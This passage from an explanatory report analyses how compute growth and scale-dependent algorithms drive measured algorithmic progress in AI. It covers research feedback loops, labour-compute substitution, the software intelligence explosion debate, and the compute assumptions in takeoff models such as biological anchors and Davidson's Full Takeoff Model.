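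Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, how much compute this error wastes. They assumed Hoffmann's equation for loss was correct, used it to find the loss that Kaplan's division would produce at each compute budget, and then calculated how much compute the best division would need to reach that loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the best division is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Matching the loss of Kaplan's model would take 3.7 times less compute if that compute were divided in the best way.

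Their formula gives these gains at other budgets:

| Training compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the better division |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× |
| 10^25 FLOP | 46× |

As compute grows, the gain first shrinks and then increases, because Kaplan's rule is nearly right at around 10^19 FLOP. No single ratio β/α describes the gain, although it approaches a power law in very large runs.

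It is unclear how much of this gain should count as algorithmic progress. A team with a 2020 recipe and a hundred times the compute would probably have tested a few ways to divide that compute before the main run. METR's definition gives the old team three months to adapt, in which time it might recover much of the gain, and this would lower the measured efficiency of newer methods. The larger figures in the table also describe runs that no sensible team would have carried out.

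### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the gain over an LSTM in the largest runs of each year. Their figures changed considerably between versions of the paper, and commentators mostly quote the first:

| Change | Revised version, to 2023 | First version, to 2023 | First version, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 725× | 846× |
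| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× | 6,930× | 21,400× |

Gundlach and colleagues' published abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives the figure of 6,930. In the revised version, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' 22,000 is 6.5 times the total of 3,360. The gap might come from better data, better tokenisation or many small innovations.

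The annual rate depends on when the period starts. Gundlach and colleagues give the total for 2017 to 2023, but they also compare it with estimates that start in 2012, when a similar LSTM was already possible. A factor of 3,360 works out to 3.9 times a year over the six years from 2017, or 2.1 times a year over the eleven years from 2012.

The 88% overstates how much algorithmic progress came from growing compute, because someone had to invent the transformer, and it was already far better than an LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares actual progress with progress at fixed compute in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using the first version of the paper. The efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold in runs whose compute grew as it actually did, but would have been only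 155-fold in runs held at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 155 is about half of 21,400, so roughly half of the reconstructed gain depended on growth in compute. Without that growth, the doubling time of efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to about 13.

Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. The scale-independent changes together gave only a 2.6-fold gain over the eight years, a doubling time of almost six years. With these changes alone, developers with fixed budgets would have made very little progress in pre-training after 2017. But these figures leave out better data, which helped more than better recipes in the small-scale experiments described earlier.

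### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

Suppose a developer trains the same transformer design every year with 4.5 times more compute, and β/α is 1.4 relative to an LSTM. The growth in effective compute depends on which older algorithm the developer compares it with:

| Reference algorithm | Growth in physical compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
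| LSTM | 4.5× | 1.8× | 8.2× |
| The same transformer | 4.5× | 1.0× | 4.5× |

Both rows describe the same models, whose reducible loss falls by 13% a year. The LSTM row has more effective compute because an LSTM would need a rapidly growing budget to keep up, not because the models improve any faster. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers, if the mixture-of-experts gain is the same at every scale. (The revised exponents, with the paper's compute growth of 4.2 times a year, would imply about 75% instead of 63%.)

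Efficiency measured against an old algorithm can therefore grow steadily without new inventions. For example, the efficiency of transformers relative to LSTMs could keep rising for years after the last improvement in transformers, as long as training runs kept growing.

A modern reference is usually safer for forecasting. If a forecaster compares modern transformers of different sizes to estimate how much capability each tenfold increase in compute adds, the estimate already includes the transformer's steeper curve. Adding the extra growth from the LSTM row would count the same advantage twice. An LSTM reference can still give a correct forecast, but only if the forecaster also uses the capability gain measured per tenfold increase in LSTM compute, since that gain is much smaller.

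Past estimates of algorithmic progress can include the scale effect whatever reference is chosen. Ho and colleagues measured progress across years when the field moved from recurrent networks to transformers, and their main equation assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If the gains actually grew with compute, the equation would count the effect of added compute as progress over time. Projecting that rate into a period of constant compute would then overestimate progress.

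### Other evidence, and mixture-of-experts models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mainly by surveying published results. They call an innovation "compute-dependent" if it helps little or even hurts in small runs but helps a lot in large ones. They estimate that the transformer brought a compute gain of 20 to 50 times, based on the translation tests in the paper that introduced it. In one of these tests, the best earlier model used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a small transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18.

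*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a newsletter essay by a member of the same team, puts the compute-dependent share of past gains at perhaps 99%. On a logarithmic scale, the team's estimates for individual innovations imply a share of 86–89%, very close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%.

Their own experiments are much weaker evidence. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each change:

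| Change | Classified as | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory. The gains from both grew with model size, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither gain exceeded 1. The combined gain from the changes that were supposed to be independent of scale fell by half, which suggests that their benefit shrinks with scale. Two model sizes that differ by a factor of 2.2 cannot establish either trend. The results also seem to contain an error. The larger model ended with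 a lower loss with sparse attention (3.418) than without it (3.542), which by the paper's definition should mean a gain above 1.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models from other people's results, without training any themselves. The 7 comes from a comparison with an ordinary model at equal compute. The 11 comes from dividing the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B by those of DeepSeek-V3. It deserves little weight because the two models differ in data, chips and much else.

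Gundlach and colleagues instead assume a constant gain of at most 2 times, because most of the studies they reviewed found about that or less. Forethought disputes this, citing two studies of how such models scale. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain keeps rising with compute. The estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale, but both are well above 2 times.

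Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up the comparison. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' study, argues that the two designs need very different amounts of data per active parameter at equal compute, so an experiment that gives both the same amount will underestimate the advantage of mixture-of-experts models.

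If mixture-of-experts models gave a gain of 7 instead of 2, the reconstruction's revised total for 2023 would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, within a factor of 2 of Ho and colleagues' estimate. Scale-dependent changes would then account for about 97% of the logarithmic gain. Efficiency measured against ordinary transformers would also have been growing with compute, so the scale effect would remain even with a more modern reference.

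### How far the curves can be extended

The main weakness of the reconstruction is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Anson Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs less than 10^17. The 2023 estimate is for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted their curves only to results above 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM exponent depends on less than a tenfold range of compute. Even transformers' 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP appears to involve some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match a transformer of that scale, which is more than any LSTM in the experiments used.

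Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such distances. If better tuning raised the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.075, β/α would fall from 1.39 to 1.24. Over five orders of magnitude, this would reduce the transformer's advantage by a factor of 5.6. The paper's revision halved the transformer's estimated advantage in 2023 from 725 to 352, which gives a sense of how sensitive the result is.

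The transformer's exponent is better supported than the LSTM's. Another study with the same tokeniser and slightly different data found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers, although Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokeniser and different data. Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how LSTMs scale, and they could not search extensively for the best settings at every size. Removing dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Along the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which is more than the transformer's measured advantage at 10^15 FLOP.

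Comparisons at intermediate scale suggest that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, though how large it had become by 2023 is much less certain. The first version of the paper extrapolated an advantage of about 91 times for the largest runs of 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated 60 times for the same change, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP. These two estimates are lower than the extrapolation, and the translation tests did not compare the transformer only with LSTMs, but both are well above the 6-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP.

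The experiments also cover only pre-training, while much of the recent progress in AI came from post-training. Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. The scale effect cannot easily explain this, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause.

Forethought thinks it fairly likely that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also works better at scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. A model must solve some problems before training can strengthen whatever worked, so a very small model may have nothing to learn from. Several studies also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones. The effect would be hard to measure cleanly because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also change with model size.

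The gains from better data may instead shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped at low compute but helped less at higher compute, until it was best not to filter at all. If this holds more widely, the small-scale experiments in which better data accounted for most pre-training progress overstate its value for the largest runs.

### Progress if compute stops growing

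Scale dependence seems to imply that algorithmic progress would be slower if compute stopped growing, and Forethought agrees that this is the more obvious conclusion. If half of the past logarithmic gain depended on bigger runs, researchers with a fixed budget would have made progress at about half the speed the usual estimates suggest. A forecast for a period of fixed compute should then start from a doubling time of perhaps 13 months instead of 7 or 8. A cap on the size of training runs would also hold back capabilities for longer than the usual estimates imply.

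The same evidence can also support a faster forecast. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of what researchers could find at 10^27 FLOP. Each increase in compute may make new methods worthwhile, and some may be much more valuable than anything found earlier. An algorithm that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if researchers found it later and used it in a much larger run. If compute grew for several more years and then stopped growing, researchers could still have many such methods left to find.

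Large experiments also make these methods easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 1,000 times a well-built one would achieve, and researchers would almost certainly notice. In an experiment using 10^15 FLOP, the same mistakes could have hidden the whole advantage.

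The argument for slower progress has better evidence because it starts from a measured history, although that history involves a long extrapolation. The argument for faster progress mostly consists of reasons to distrust that history as a guide, and nobody has measured how many useful algorithms remain undiscovered at any scale. A reasonable forecast for fixed compute would therefore have a central estimate of algorithmic progress below the usual 3 to 10 times a year, with a wide range around it. The 13-month doubling time would need adjustment before being used as the central estimate, because it includes one invention as important as the transformer in eight years and leaves out most gains from data and post-training. A period of fixed compute might last only a year or two. It could easily pass without another such invention, or it could include one that brings gains immediately because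 the hardware to use it already exists.

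## Compute as an input to research on better algorithms

Growth in physical compute also raises effective compute through research, because companies use much of their compute to test ideas for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The size of this effect depends partly on how well labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and the few estimates of that support opposite conclusions.

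### The law of idea production

Most models of AI research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives growth. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for the research input, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when the research input grows. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. (It has nothing to do with the scaling exponents called β in earlier sections.)

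Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.82. Doubling the research input then speeds up growth by a factor of 1.5, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by a factor of 1.8. To see where these opposing forces settle, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to time:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_R − β × g_A

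Here g_R is the growth rate of the research input. If efficiency is growing fast, the second term is larger than the first and growth slows down. If efficiency is growing slowly, growth speeds up. In the long run the terms are equal, so

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

Algorithmic efficiency therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research input. If the input stops growing, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

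Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) base a forecast on this law in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They argue that growth approaches its long-run rate within months because research inputs are growing fast. With a λ of 0.6 and inputs growing 4.5 times a year, half of any gap between growth and its long-run rate closes in about nine months. If the logarithmic growth rate of the inputs halved, this would take about 18 months.

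### Experiment compute as the only input

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only research input that matters. In the running example, training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. If experiment compute grows as fast as training compute,

λ/β = ln 3 / ln 4.5 = 1.10 / 1.50 = 0.73

Each 1% of compute growth then adds 1% to effective compute directly and another 0.73% through research. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved, from a factor of 4.5 a year to 2.1, efficiency growth would eventually fall from a factor of 3 a year to 1.7, and effective compute growth would fall from a factor of 13.5 a year to 3.7.

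The 0.73 follows from the assumptions rather than from a measurement of compute's effect. One assumption is that growing compute caused all past algorithmic progress, although staff numbers, data budgets and outside research grew over the same years. The figure also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, λ/β would be 1.53.

This total includes the scale effect. In the previous section's example, larger training runs alone raised efficiency by a factor of 1.8 a year, which leaves a factor of 1.6 for research and reduces λ/β to 0.33. Each 1% of compute growth would still add 1.73% to effective compute, but 0.4 percentage points of that would come from the scale effect as soon as training runs grew, and only 0.33 points would be delayed until new research was done.

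### Adding human researchers

A simple way to include labour is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies powers of the two inputs:

R = K^ε × W^(1−ε)

K is experiment compute and W is research labour. The exponent ε is the elasticity of the research input R with respect to compute, so 1% more compute raises R by ε%.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate ε from research budgets. If a company spends efficiently, it will keep buying compute until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of labour. Then ε equals compute's share of research spending, which they guess is between 0.59 and 0.75, and they use 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning but note that if companies choose badly, the shares reflect only what the companies believe each input is worth.

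OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year in Ho and Whitfill's data. Applying that rate to the running example, the research input grows at a logarithmic rate of

0.67 × 1.50 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.29

and λ/β is 1.10 / 1.29, or 0.85. Compute has a weight of only 0.67 in the research input, so 1% more compute growth adds 0.57% through research. The total effect on effective compute falls from 1.73% to 1.57%, and hiring accounts for about a fifth of algorithmic progress.

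The lower figure is right if hiring continues when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for both hiring and compute, so hiring may well slow too. If growth in labour and compute fell in the same proportion, the effect would be as large as in the model without labour.

The difference is small. Halving compute growth lowers the growth of effective compute by 50% in the compute-only model and by 45% if hiring continues as before. Whitfill and colleagues also get about 45% for the time horizon, but they apply the weight of 0.67 to labour, while Ho and Whitfill apply it to compute. Correcting this changes the 45% figure by only a few percentage points.

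### Compute that runs AI researchers

Once AI systems can do research, compute provides labour as well as experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write total research labour as

W = H + A × K_w / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_w is the compute that runs AI workers, and c is the compute needed to run one worker at the reference level of efficiency. More chips mean more workers, and so do better algorithms, if gains in training efficiency also reduce the compute needed to run a model.

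Suppose AI workers do all the research and the company divides its compute between workers and experiments in fixed proportions. Labour then grows with A × K, and the Cobb-Douglas research input becomes proportional to K × A^(1−ε). Putting this into the long-run result gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_K / (1 − (1−ε) × λ/β)

With the values from the running example, g_A is 0.85 × 1.50 / 0.72, or about 1.8. Algorithmic efficiency would grow by a factor of about 6 a year instead of 3, even with no faster growth in compute. Each 1% of compute growth would add about 2.2% to effective compute. The research workforce would grow about 27-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for human staff.

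This calculation treats every AI worker as a copy of the same researcher. Forethought's calculator for estimating the speedup also allows the quality of AI researchers to rise as compute grows. In both approaches, automation can speed up progress without a software intelligence explosion, as long as compute keeps growing.

Automation may also be incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between technology that increases the amount of AI research done per unit of compute and technology that reduces the number of tasks only humans can do. Its model treats research tasks as complements, so too little work on one task limits the value of work on the others. Extra chips help with the first effect but do not by themselves remove the human-only tasks. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would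 slow progress.

Companies are already moving compute into this use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on such work, but they think it probably still makes up a small share of research spending compared with staff and experiments.

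Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a response to Josephson that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress about twofold if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same. If AI had fully automated the research, he estimated that the same cut would slow progress about 3.5-fold, because there would be fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. He assumed a Cobb-Douglas function in which progress depends roughly on the square root of compute, so a fivefold cut with the same researchers would slow progress by a factor of about 2.2.

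These judgements concern the immediate effect of a one-off cut in compute, not the effect of slower compute growth. Under the idea-production law with compute as the only input, a fivefold cut followed by normal growth would leave compute and algorithms about 13 months behind their old path. Efficiency growth would then return to its former rate. Slower compute growth would lower efficiency growth for as long as it continued.

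### Can labour replace experiments?

The Cobb-Douglas function has no upper limit on what labour can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Many economists use a more flexible formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = [a × K^ρ + (1−a) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets the relative importance of compute and labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how strongly a company shifts towards an input that becomes relatively cheaper. At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of research however much labour the company adds.

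The table uses equal weights and shows how many times faster research would run with more labour and the same compute, if the rate of progress were proportional to R:

| ρ | σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.5× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
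| 0 | 1 | 32× | 316× | no limit |

The choice of ρ also determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible in the long run. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for one, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that physical compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, efficiency growth accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, (1−ε) × λ/β must exceed 1, the same threshold at which the formula for automated research stops giving a finite growth rate. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

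With an ε of 0.67, the Cobb-Douglas condition is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimate λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from the number of published papers, and get central values above 1 with wide uncertainty. If compute is fixed, those values fall to a third, and all are below 1. In the running example, the relevant figure is 0.28.

### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

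An earlier Epoch AI essay took an elasticity of 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4) from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that estimates from other industries are weak evidence about AI research.

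One of Davidson's objections is that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also tend to cover short periods. Labour replaces capital more easily over longer ones, because businesses find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise research this way in days or weeks.

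The studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. A bottleneck that limits the gains from adding workers might limit the gains from having better workers less.

Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar argument about training runs.

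Better algorithms make up for limited experiment compute only if experiments can stay small. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest training runs, better algorithms do not help, because the company will also use them to make its largest runs more capable. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier-scale experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. That is decent evidence against a hard limit, but the fall may have been small at any one company. From 2023 to 2025, for example, OpenAI's total compute grew nearly as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs.

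Davidson also thinks the usual economic values of ρ imply absurdly low limits on the speed of progress. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software, so he finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But the maximum speed is itself in dispute, and his figures come from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low limits instead.

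In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue for faster progress. They imagine an AI company with today's compute but fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers to make much more.

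The inference is reasonable but gives little guidance about the size of the gain, because labour can be valuable at today's level even if adding more would help little. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth of today's level would slow research about fourfold, while increasing it tenfold would speed research up only 2.4-fold.

Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, he expects compute to limit progress mainly in the later stages. The table partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labour, research is about three times slower at −0.2 than at 0, but with 100,000 times the labour it is about 16 times slower.

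### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how much each company's compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to researchers.

In their first model, the inputs are labour and raw research compute. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. They repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

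| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. Labour and compute would then be easy to exchange, and fixed compute need not stop an explosion. An elasticity near zero means the opposite, that extra labour is almost useless without more large experiments. (The model does not allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

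The results differ because compute became much cheaper per operation while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. The largest models grew quickly enough to outweigh the fall in the price of each operation.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and it makes the second estimate depend entirely on how headcount varied with relative prices after accounting for training compute. The first estimate seems more robust, but it falls below 1, the most important threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently, though they describe the results of that check as qualitatively similar.

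Ho and Whitfill also see problems with the idea-production law. Economists designed it for inputs that grow a few per cent a year, not by orders of magnitude. It sets no hard limit on parallel research, so it implies that enough researchers could in principle make unlimited progress in five minutes. The research input is also hard to measure, because companies borrow ideas from universities and other fields. Including academic research would probably lower the measured growth of inputs and so raise λ/β.

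For these reasons, Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. A company or funder could give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show how much research needs near-frontier experiments. These tests would be expensive because checking a method at the frontier takes a frontier-scale run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

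### Measuring the feedback loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between the production functions. They ask whether today's AI speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, λ/β
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability
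- the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency

They set the first to 1, because efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each grown about threefold a year. For the third, they measure capability by the exponential of Epoch AI's capabilities index and estimate a value of 6.5, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

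Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high. Faster engineering also raises research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs other inputs, including experiments.

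In this framework, a shortage of compute would lower the second quantity, because more capable AI would add less to research effort if the company lacked chips for experiments or for running AI workers. Growth in compute could relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower loop in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. They give the condition for that loop to sustain acceleration but do not estimate it.

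The 15% threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would be about 12%, assuming the index rises 15 points a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. Changing only the return to research would lower the threshold to about 7%, but the 6.5 would also have to fall, as the capability gained per doubling of effective compute does whenever the estimate of algorithmic progress rises. The estimated effect of 9% is below both 15% and 12%, but it is an average since early 2025, and AI's contribution to research has been growing.

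## How the main takeoff models represent compute growth

The main takeoff models all multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, but they differ in what drives compute growth. In Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, compute follows trends set outside the model. In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, compute growth depends on investment, and AI that automates work can speed it up. The AI Futures Model also uses a preset compute path, but it represents in more detail how compute contributes to research. Each model also needs a rule for converting effective compute into a measure of AI capability, and this rule can affect the forecast more than the compute path does.

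### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report forecasts "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes the core of her report as a model with three factors:

- the compute needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, given as a probability distribution that leaves some chance that no amount would be enough
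- algorithmic progress, which lowers this requirement at a steady exponential rate
- the compute of the largest training run, which rises as hardware improves and developers spend more

Transformative AI becomes possible once the largest training run meets the compute requirement. Halving the requirement has the same effect as doubling the compute, so this is another form of the identity E = A × C.

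The distribution is extremely wide, partly because it is uncertain how long a model must think for each piece of training data. Increasing that time from ten seconds to a month raises the requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

Cotra's growth rates now look low. According to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra expected hardware price-performance to double every 2.5 years and assumed the same doubling time for algorithms. Spending on the largest training run would grow only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion. Effective compute would then grow by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 1.8), compared with 1.13 orders of magnitude a year in the running example. Algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, well below the range of 3 to 10 that now seems most defensible.

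The model includes only the direct effect of compute growth, so algorithms would still improve at their assumed rate if compute grew twice as fast. It also assumes that AI gives no help with research before the requirement is met, so it can't be used to estimate how long a takeoff would last.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson kept Cotra's idea of a training requirement but replaced the fixed trends with growth that depends on spending and research. He also added partial automation, so AI can help with research before it can do everything.

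In his model, spending on the largest training run is the world's spending on AI compute times the share of that compute the run uses. A simple version of the calculation, without any help from AI, uses these rates:

| Component | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute in the largest run | 2.1×, up to a limit | 0.31 |
| World spending on AI compute | 1.26× | 0.10 |
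| Hardware price-performance | 1.26× at first | 0.10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.36× | 0.13 |
| Effective compute | 4.4× | 0.65 |

(Davidson's report also describes the first rate as a tripling each year, but only a factor of about two fits his totals.)

The share is the fastest-growing component and the first to reach its limit. In 2023 Davidson thought it could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude, and he expected only one or two of these to remain by 2030. After the share reaches its limit, the other three components add only about a third of an order of magnitude a year. Davidson uses rounder figures for total growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year before the limit and 0.4 after it.

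Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of price-performance. He expects annual spending on this research to grow about 17% a year after investors "wake up" to AI's potential, which he assumes happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. But growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to rise from 5% to more than 10% a year, so faster hardware improvement comes well after the increase in annual spending.

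Algorithms follow a version of the idea-production law, in which each doubling of cumulative software research brings about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. This research uses physical compute both for experiments and to run AI workers, which can use up to about 20% of the world's compute. The model therefore includes the research effect as well as the direct effect. It leaves out the scale effect, since an algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in every run.

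### From effective compute to automated tasks

Davidson's model converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his best guess, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36, measured in 2020 algorithms. The 10,000-fold difference between these levels is the "effective FLOP gap", and takeoff is the time it takes to cross it.

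The evidence for a gap of this size is weak, and Davidson considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold possible. GPT-3 used about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and he guesses that two more steps of that size might be enough, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain size with intelligence in people and chimpanzees suggests about two orders of magnitude. However, brains are poor evidence about systems that can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. An AI with such uneven abilities might do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest.

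Davidson's estimate of how long takeoff lasts changes as he adds detail:

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without automation | 8 years |
| Full model without automation | about 12 years |
| Full model with automation | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | about 3 years |

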